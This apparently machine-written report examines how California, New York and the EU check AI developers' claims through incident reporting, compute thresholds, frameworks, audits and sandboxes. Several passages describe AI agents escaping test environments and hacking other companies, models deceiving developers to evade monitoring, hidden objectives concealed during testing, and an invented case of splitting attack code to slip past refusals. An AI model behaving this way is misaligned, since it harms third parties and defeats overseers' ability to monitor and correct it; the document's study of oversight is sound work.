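# Regulators and registries as checkers of AI developers' claims: sandboxes, reporting requirements and their limits

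## What checking a developer's claim means

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish test scores, describe safeguards, explain how they built their models and sometimes admit that a model failed. Customers and officials take most of these claims on trust because the company holds the evidence. But between them, governments in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have begun to require accident reports, keep public lists of AI systems, supervise trials, run their own tests and pursue companies over false advertising.

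Here, a claim is a statement that could be true or false, made by a developer about a system's performance, safety, development or incidents. "We tested the model for six weeks before release" is a claim, but "We take safety seriously" is not, because nothing could show it to be false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.

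How well a government can check a developer's claim depends on where the information is held. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) separates upstream information, which the developer holds (training data, design documents, test protocols, error rates before release), from downstream information, which arises once people use the product (operating logs, complaints, incident records). Only the developer can supply some upstream facts, such as where the training data came from. Outsiders have even less information about models that a company uses only in-house, because these models generate no user reports, press coverage or scrutiny from competitors. As a result, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently determine which of these systems exist or what they can do.

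### Four kinds of claim

Performance claims are usually the easiest to test. Suppose a company claims its software "reads chest X-rays with 94 per cent accuracy". To test this, an official needs access to the software and a set of X-rays the company has never seen, with diagnoses confirmed by doctors. The official also needs to ask what the figure measures, because if 94 of every 100 patients in the company's sample were healthy, a program that always answered "healthy" would also have scored 94 per cent.

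A safety claim concerns what a system will not do, for example that a chatbot never tells users to stop taking prescribed medicine. The evidence would come from testers who try hard to provoke that advice and from a sample of real conversations. Even a thousand good answers would not prove the claim, since a single bad one would refute it. Claims about hidden objectives are harder to check. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of behaviour can show that a model has a capability but cannot establish that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals such an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

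Process claims are about what the company did, such as "An outside team tested the model before release, and we fixed every serious fault it found." Nobody can confirm such a claim by running the finished model, because there is little evidence in it of how the company made its decisions. That evidence is in contracts, dated logs, internal messages and the memories of staff.

It is hard to check that a company has reported every incident. If it states that "our delivery robots injured two people this year", confirming those two injuries is fairly simple. Finding an unreported third means searching hospital records, insurance claims and complaints, or hearing from an employee willing to talk.

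### Where the idea of a verifiable claim comes from

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence have long argued about safety by stating a claim, collecting evidence and explaining how the evidence supports the claim. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues applied this approach to AI developers. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. The researchers asked developers to make "verifiable claims" instead, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. They proposed ten mechanisms to support such claims, including institutional ones such as outside audits and incident sharing, and technical ones such as audit trails in software and more precise measurement of computing power.

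Only one of the report's ten recommendations names governments, calling for public funding bodies to pay for computing power for academics so that people without a financial stake could repeat what companies had done. The report also mentions governments as possible auditors, or as backers of an independent auditing body that could impose sanctions. Brundage and colleagues held that private audits should complement regulation, not replace it. They also thought that experience with voluntary incident sharing might inform later government rules on reporting, of the kind that California, New York and the EU have since adopted.

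The 2020 report acknowledges that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, though the public mostly cares about the general ones. Incident sharing can show that a company finds and admits failures, but cannot by itself show that the company has admitted all of them. Even a claim proved false may stand if the people it harms lack the power to force a correction, and the report considers regulation necessary in such cases. Building on this, *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that contracts will not bind unwilling laboratories and that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems requires laws that provide for licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for at least mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and legal protection for employees who speak out.

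### The steps of checking

A public body can do six things with a claim. Few bodies have the power to do all of them, and the six need not come in this order.

1. Receive it. The developer sends a self-report, meaning information that reaches the body only because the developer supplied it. The body gains a dated statement that it can later hold against the company.
2. Publish it. Customers, rivals, researchers and the company's own staff can now compare the statement with what they know, and some of them will object.
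3. Demand more. Officials choose the question. They can ask for raw results in place of a summary, or for tests that the company never mentioned. The developer still writes the answers but no longer picks the subject.
4. Test the system. Officials or their contractors run it themselves, on tasks that the developer has not seen.
5. Inspect records or premises. Officials read the original documents and question the people who wrote them.
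6. Impose a sanction, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the product.

The first five steps draw on more and more evidence that the developer does not control. A sanction, by contrast, reveals little about the system, but the prospect of one gives the developer more to lose by answering falsely at any earlier step. A company that contests a fine may also have to defend its evidence in court.

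Inspection can be extensive where the law allows it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), national authorities under EU law can have full access to documentation and datasets, see source code under certain conditions, make unannounced visits, and obtain product samples and take them apart. *The Closing Window* adds the option of resident inspectors, modelled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) would place outside evaluators inside the developer with the same access as its own risk staff, and have them publish reports at least quarterly. Even with access, a supervisor depends on the laboratory for the expertise to interpret what it sees, as *Who Can Say No?* concedes about its own proposal.

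*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of audit and roughly estimates their costs. Its proposals concern private auditors, but a government tester faces the same trade-off between thoroughness and cost. At the lowest level, which costs 300,000 to 600,000 dollars, an auditor spends a few weeks with the system, largely accepts the company's statements and cannot detect intentional concealment. The second level takes months, costs a million dollars or more and relies mainly on evidence the auditor has gathered directly. Only the upper two levels, at several million dollars a year, are meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was yet feasible.

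### Reporting duties, registers and regulatory sandboxes

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public body about certain events or facts, often by a deadline. A car maker may have to report a crash, and a model developer may have to report a security breach. Every reporting duty includes the first step of checking, which is receiving the report. Many reporting laws also let the body demand more information, and some require it to publish the reports or a summary.

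A register, or registry, is a list of AI systems that a public body keeps. The body normally only receives and publishes information. An entry shows that someone submitted a form, but whether an official examined the system first depends on the register. A regulator reviews devices before they appear on the US list of AI-enabled medical devices, while other lists reproduce what the developer or user of a system entered.

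A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises the development or testing of a product for a limited time under agreed conditions. (Engineers also use "sandbox" for the isolated computer system in which they run a model, but "test environment" is clearer.) FARI (2025), a Brussels AI institute, traces the idea to financial regulation about ten years earlier. It then spread to transport, energy, telecommunications and health, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), and the UK and Norway had set up versions for AI before the EU wrote them into law. The EU AI Act's *Chapter VI* defines one as "a controlled framework set up by a competent authority" in which companies can develop, train, validate and test an innovative system, where appropriate in real-world conditions.

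In a sandbox, the regulator helps a company work out what the law requires, may watch a trial, and records the activities and results in an exit report, as the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes for Germany. The regulator thus receives information, asks further questions and supervises some testing. The purpose is to get compliant products to market faster, especially those from small firms. A regulator can therefore learn a good deal from a sandbox about companies that want its help.

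### Training compute as a threshold

Reporting duties need a rule for who must report. For the most capable general-purpose models, lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked example. One NVIDIA A100, a processor for AI work, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that ideal rate, a developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, to reach 10^25 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the law's category of models with systemic risk. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26, the figure that California and New York now use.

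*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says the main reason for using compute thresholds is that they easily, if imperfectly, identify potentially dangerous models in advance. A company can calculate a model's training compute cheaply and estimate it before training begins. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as an initial filter for deciding who gets a closer look, and would use better measures of risk to choose safeguards.

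But the compute figure is itself a claim by the developer. Heim and Koessler count it as an advantage that outsiders such as cloud providers could confirm the figure without seeing trade secrets. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying the reported number or discovering an undisclosed training run. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified 33 public models above 10^25 by about mid-2025. Where developers had published too little, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It could not rule out that another 22 models were also above the threshold.

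Training compute also doesn't capture everything that makes a model capable. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass may take only 10^24 if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. A model trained with 10^24 operations would fall below both the EU and the US thresholds.

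A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

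### One claim, followed through

In this invented example, a developer launches a model with the claim "our model cannot help an attacker", where an attacker is someone who wants to break into computers. The findings that follow are also invented.

Nobody can check that sentence as it stands, because even a model that explains how passwords work helps an attacker a little. In its self-report, the company makes a narrower claim, that the model never gained control of the target machine in 300 attempts at a set of break-in exercises. The regulator now knows which tests the company chose to describe, but not whether it left others out. Even taken at face value, no successes in 300 independent attempts is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who ran the model a thousand times could expect around ten successes.

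Once the regulator publishes the report, security researchers try the model. One discovers that it refuses to write an attack program but will write the same program in five innocent-looking pieces. This casts doubt on the company's claim before any official has tested the system. Publication would have achieved much less if the company had kept the model in-house. If researchers had reported no problems, that would have meant little, since perhaps nobody had looked.

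The regulator demands the full transcripts, which show that the company stopped every attempt after ten minutes. Given Ansari's account of extra computing at the time of use, that limit could easily hide a real ability. Still, the regulator is reading only the documents the company chose to hand over.

So officials run the exercises again, with the safety filters off and a full day for each attempt, and the model breaks into four of the target machines. If it had failed every time, they could have written something close to the sample conclusion that *Frontier AI Auditing* offers for its lowest level: three weeks of testing found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That would not prove the model lacks the ability, because testers may not have the skill to draw it out, or the model may hide it. Examining a model's internal activity can help detect such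 hiding. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which this method caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers with 1 per cent false alarms, but it needed access that independent verifiers do not have under current rules.

Inspectors find that a researcher had reported similar break-ins to managers a month before the launch, so the company knew that its claim was false. No test could have shown this. The inspectors also find a second, stronger model that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an auditor's mistake of approving the most visible system and missing a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Inspectors can make the same mistake if the second model runs on rented machines that nobody mentions to them, and they have no record to read if a researcher gave a warning only in conversation.

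The regulator's power to punish the company for a false statement depends on where the statement appeared, because an advertisement, a compulsory report and an answer to a formal demand may fall under different laws, or under none. A fine would give the next developer a reason to write something an official can check, such as "we saw no successful break-in in 300 attempts of ten minutes each", though it would not make the model safer.

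## California and New York: reports to a state office

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It requires the companies that train the largest models to publish safety plans, make no false statements about catastrophic risk, and report certain serious failures to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. The law does not let the office demand transcripts or send in inspectors, as the regulator in the earlier invented example could. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, has much the same design but requires companies to report to a financial regulator.

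### Who must publish what

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later training such as fine-tuning. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts most of the duties only on large frontier developers. These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous year.

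No company has to register. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the law assumes that regulators will identify the covered developers themselves, though developers supply the compute figure. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered.

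A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it responds if so, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles incidents and in-house use. The company must review the framework at least once a year and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change. The Act sets no minimum standard for the contents. For example, a framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but a company that hardly uses any could say so.

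When a company releases a new model, or a substantially changed version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer has to give only basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in the system card, the technical document that laboratories commonly publish with a model. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the Act gives no official a right to see it.

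A model used only by the company's own staff never needs a transparency report, because that duty begins when outsiders get access. For in-house use, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk", every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. This duty covers only assessments the company makes, and its own framework largely determines when it makes one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that the contents of reports on in-house models may be difficult to verify, and suggests that outside evaluators could help. It also suggests that companies could publish redacted versions of these summaries at little extra cost.

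### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Frontier developers of either size must report a "critical safety incident". The Act limits the term to four kinds of event:

1. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The statutory phrase is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" the weights, and it applies only if death or bodily injury results.
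2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. Any loss of control over a frontier model that causes "death or bodily injury".
4. Deception by the model itself. The model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only where the manner of it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

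A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage above a billion dollars, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

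Suppose an AI agent gets out of its test environment, breaks into another company and copies its customer records. The clean-up costs 20 million dollars, a fiftieth of the billion-dollar threshold, and the developer's loss of control over the model causes no death or injury. The remaining ground for a report is deception. If the agent made no attempt to hide what it was doing, the developer probably has nothing to report. If the agent did hide it, the developer still has to decide whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and it makes that judgement before any official has heard of the case.

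So a near miss is reportable only under the deception clause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that such a clause determines whether an event that has not yet done harm is reportable. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether any of the 2026 incidents met the threshold, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the software platform Hugging Face.

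A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both periods start at discovery, so neither deadline applies to an incident the developer has not noticed. California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that had worked to hack other companies "in some instances undetected for months".

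### What the office can do with a report

The report is short. The form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved in-house use. Developers file through an online portal that the office runs from its cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Members of the public can use the same portal. The office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

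The office may then pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. The Act gives the office no power to demand logs, run the model, question staff or enter a building. The office can take the first of the six steps of checking and a restricted form of the second. If a company describes a serious loss of control in two bland sentences, officials can call and ask for more detail, but the company can decline.

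Journalists and researchers cannot fill the gap by requesting the files either, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The legislature exempted them because, it said, they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a sensible reason to withhold a report about an unpatched software flaw, but the exemption has no time limit, so it still applies after the flaw is fixed.

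The public will get a yearly summary, first due on 1 January 2027. It will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents that the office has reviewed, excluding anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train models above 10^26 operations, and the definition of an incident is narrow, so the totals are likely to be small. Readers will not know which companies had the incidents, so they cannot compare the count with what those companies said in public. The Attorney General must produce a similar summary of reports from employees.

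### False statements, fines and employees

SB 53 does give the state legal grounds to act against false claims. No frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

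A company must meet both conditions of that exception. Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no meaningful help with building a biological weapon, while unpublished tests suggest otherwise. Even if its executives sincerely believed the announcement, they would have broken the law if no reasonable person could have believed it after seeing the tests. But someone would have to find those tests, and only the Attorney General can sue. General state law allows that office to subpoena documents, but it needs a reason to start investigating.

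Of SB 53's provisions, those on whistleblowing come closest to an independent source of evidence about what happens inside a company. The Act protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the Act. Their employer may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern.

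The penalty is up to one million dollars per violation, depending on severity, for a false statement, an unreported incident, a missing document or a failure to follow the company's own framework. For a company that only just qualifies as large, a million dollars is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause mentions only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the Act sets no fine for those that fail to do so.

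### What lawmakers cut

California nearly adopted a law that required more checking. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and the Attorney General could have read the unredacted audit report on request, according to the bill digest on Legiplex. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that critics objected to new liability for harm done by AI, compulsory shutdown capabilities and mandatory customer checks by cloud providers.

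Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He then appointed a group of academics, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

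Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much narrower from the start, and legislators narrowed it again in the summer of 2025. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, lists the cuts and describes them all as made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. Anthropic, which would have to comply with it, supported it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

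| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, earlier drafts | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Size threshold | Model cost over $100 million to train | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for the full duties |
| Who could adjust the scope | Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
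| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

Dropping the audits was the largest loss for anyone who wants to check companies' claims. An auditor would have examined whether a company complied with the law, whereas under SB 53 the company describes its own compliance. The committee's analysis contains no argument that audits would not have worked. Two other cuts look more important now than they probably did in 2025. Legislators limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, and they removed whistleblower protection for contractors. They did broaden the definition of catastrophic risk, lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths in the summer draft to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final law.

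### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a large frontier developer and most of the duties California imposes. In both states, large developers must publish a framework, report critical safety incidents and submit confidential quarterly summaries of risk from in-house use. New York gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require notice within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

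Reports filed under the shorter deadline will be incomplete and sometimes wrong, because three days into an investigation a company may not know how its model got out or what it accessed. But an AI agent that is breaking into other companies' systems can do a lot of damage in two weeks, and even an incomplete report on the third day gives the state a chance to warn other targets. California's 15 days make more sense if the main purpose is to collect reliable evidence for future laws.

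The larger difference is who receives the report. The RAISE Act creates a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office identifying the company and its owners, so New York will have a list of the companies it regulates. The office can write rules to carry out the law. Developers fund the office through assessments, much as banks and insurers pay for their own supervision. California's Office of Emergency Services had to add AI to its existing work, and SB 53 lets it write rules only to designate federal reporting requirements that a company may follow instead.

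New York's office can use its own income to hire people who understand the reports, and its rule-making power to require more detail if the first reports are vague. Neither lets the state inspect a laboratory. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law modeled on California's.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest account of how to make such laws work. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for better laws later. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them.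 Government bodies then verify what the companies say.

The researchers write that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and have accessed outside databases without permission. The researchers expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious, so they think decisions made in the first years of SB 53 will shape how California manages AI risk for a long time. They single out three of these decisions.

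One decision is which companies the law should cover. California can use the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations to keep its definition up to date. Another is how detailed a framework should be, which largely determines whether anyone can check it. An investigator could check a promise to give outside evaluators at least two weeks with each model before release, but not a promise to "conduct appropriate testing". The third is how to triage incident reports, which will matter more if the public portal fills up with complaints about chatbots and officials have to find the few reports that concern a dangerous model.

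*Trust but Verify* also recommends that California go further by strengthening the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models, and by ensuring that government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also calls for a response to recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI fully automates AI research and each model helps build a better one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. They argue that much of their advice would apply to governments that adopt other kinds of law, since many will want assurance that a developer tested a model properly before release, and a report when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

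The report is generous in saying that the approach empowers government bodies to verify industry claims. SB 53 relies heavily on trust and grants few powers of verification. It provides for no audits, no government testing and no right to the documents behind a summary. It does ban false statements, protect some employees and allow the Attorney General to sue. It may also be relevant that several contributors helped develop the approach or now work for organisations it affects. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, co-led the group that first recommended "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Even so, the report calls for more evaluators and fuller incident reports, which amounts to admitting that verification has barely begun.

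### Are the reports just paperwork?

The obvious complaint about SB 53 is that companies write the required documents about themselves and nobody checks them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, argues that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important facts, including cases of models going rogue. He therefore places a high priority on forcing laboratories to accept more outside evaluators. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, told the news site CalMatters that the law may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

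The law can give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine, and more specific commitments give it more ways to do so, so a lawyer would naturally advise it to promise as little as possible. Competition for customers and staff, or fear of embarrassment, may push companies to promise more, but the Act sets no minimum for what they must promise.

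Defenders of narrow duties reasonably reply that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is therefore the right starting point. A law that prescribed particular tests in 2025 might by now require tests that every model passes. Narrow duties also cost companies little to comply with and are fairly easy to enforce, because an official can see whether a company published a framework without knowing anything about machine learning. And a company can now be penalized for breaking a published commitment that used to be voluntary.

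This defence works well for the frameworks and transparency reports, but much less well for incidents. If the point of SB 53 is to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, the most useful evidence would be near misses, since there will be many more of them than catastrophes and they show what is about to go wrong. Legislators removed most near misses from the reporting requirement when they limited it to actual harm. The state could add them back without prescribing any safety practice. This would mean more reports and some false alarms, which seems a small drawback for a law whose purpose is to inform the government.

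### Late 2026

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies are complying. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are secret. The state's listing for the yearly summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, had no report on file before the first deadline.

Politicians have changed their minds about how much checking they want. Wiener called it a mistake that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI break-in (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved "independent verification organizations" that developers may hire. If someone later sues over harm from a developer's AI, a court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and standards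 for their independence. As Moses points out, neither law requires developers to be audited.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked officials for recommendations on placing verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories, on independent checks of the documents companies must already file, on a "kill switch" for frontier models, and on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control. The recommendations that came two months later, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), say that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards. They also include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, broader incident reporting, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

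Several of these ideas were in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He has said the veto was "the right decision at the time". Wiener told CalMatters the situation was "Welcome to the team" rather than "I told you so".

On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would rewrite SB 53. It would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to a single one, require companies to report loss-of-control incidents, and allow a state agency to shut down models in an emergency. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the bill for his newsletter, writes in *RTFB* (2026) that it brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been in the first place, though he expects its technical problems to need fixing. Lawmakers also want safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California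 Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But California bills normally take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would not change what companies have to report until 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent or the governor finds another way to speed it up.

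## The EU AI Office: information requests, model reports and evaluations

The law already gives the European Union powers that California's lawmakers are still debating. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, require changes and, as a last resort, order a model off the European market. The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's FAQ.

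### Duties under Articles 53 and 55

The Act uses "provider" for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The provider gives this file to the AI Office or a national authority only on request. Providers must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models can skip the technical file and the explanation unless the model is in the systemic-risk category.

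The file must state how much computing power was used in training. Article 53 lets the Commission prescribe how to calculate such figures, to make the documentation "comparable and verifiable". A common method would make it harder to leave out a late round of fine-tuning, for example, though officials would still rely on the provider's own records.

According to the Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 55*, the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and can spread widely and significantly affect the EU market, whether through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the threshold of 10^25 training operations. *Article 55* then requires the provider to evaluate the model with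 state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave), to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The provider must also protect the model and the buildings and machines that house it.

The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or how many days count as undue delay. The Code of Practice supplies most of that detail.

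### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and soon afterwards approved as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies choose whether to sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

Each signatory writes a safety framework, as large developers must in California. The framework defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and describes the safeguards the company would need at each one. At least one tier must be beyond what the company's model can already do. The framework also explains how the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and when during development it will run extra tests. The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, send the AI Office an unredacted copy within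 five business days, and review it at least once a year. The company still chooses its own limits, but European officials, unlike Californian ones, have the right to read the parts it leaves out of the public version.

The model report is the more useful document for checking claims. It describes the model and how the company developed it, the risks the company looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it adopted. It must also justify releasing the model and identify conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For each evaluation, the company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official reading these may notice that testers gave the model too little time or stopped at its first refusal. Five samples will show a fault that affects every run, but they would miss one that affects one run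 in twenty about 77 per cent of the time.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim report straight away. The AI Office does not approve the report before release, so Europeans may be using a model for weeks before any official has read about its risks. The company must update the report if new facts undermine its reasons for releasing the model, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

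The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. A company can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The model report must include the evaluators' findings or explain why there are none. This goes well beyond California's rule, though the company still picks the evaluator.

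For serious incidents, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm in which the model was involved | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

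The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. While the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and it files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the company's response, the root cause and any related pattern of near misses, but a near miss alone does not require a report. The Code is stricter about stolen weights than California's law, which requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

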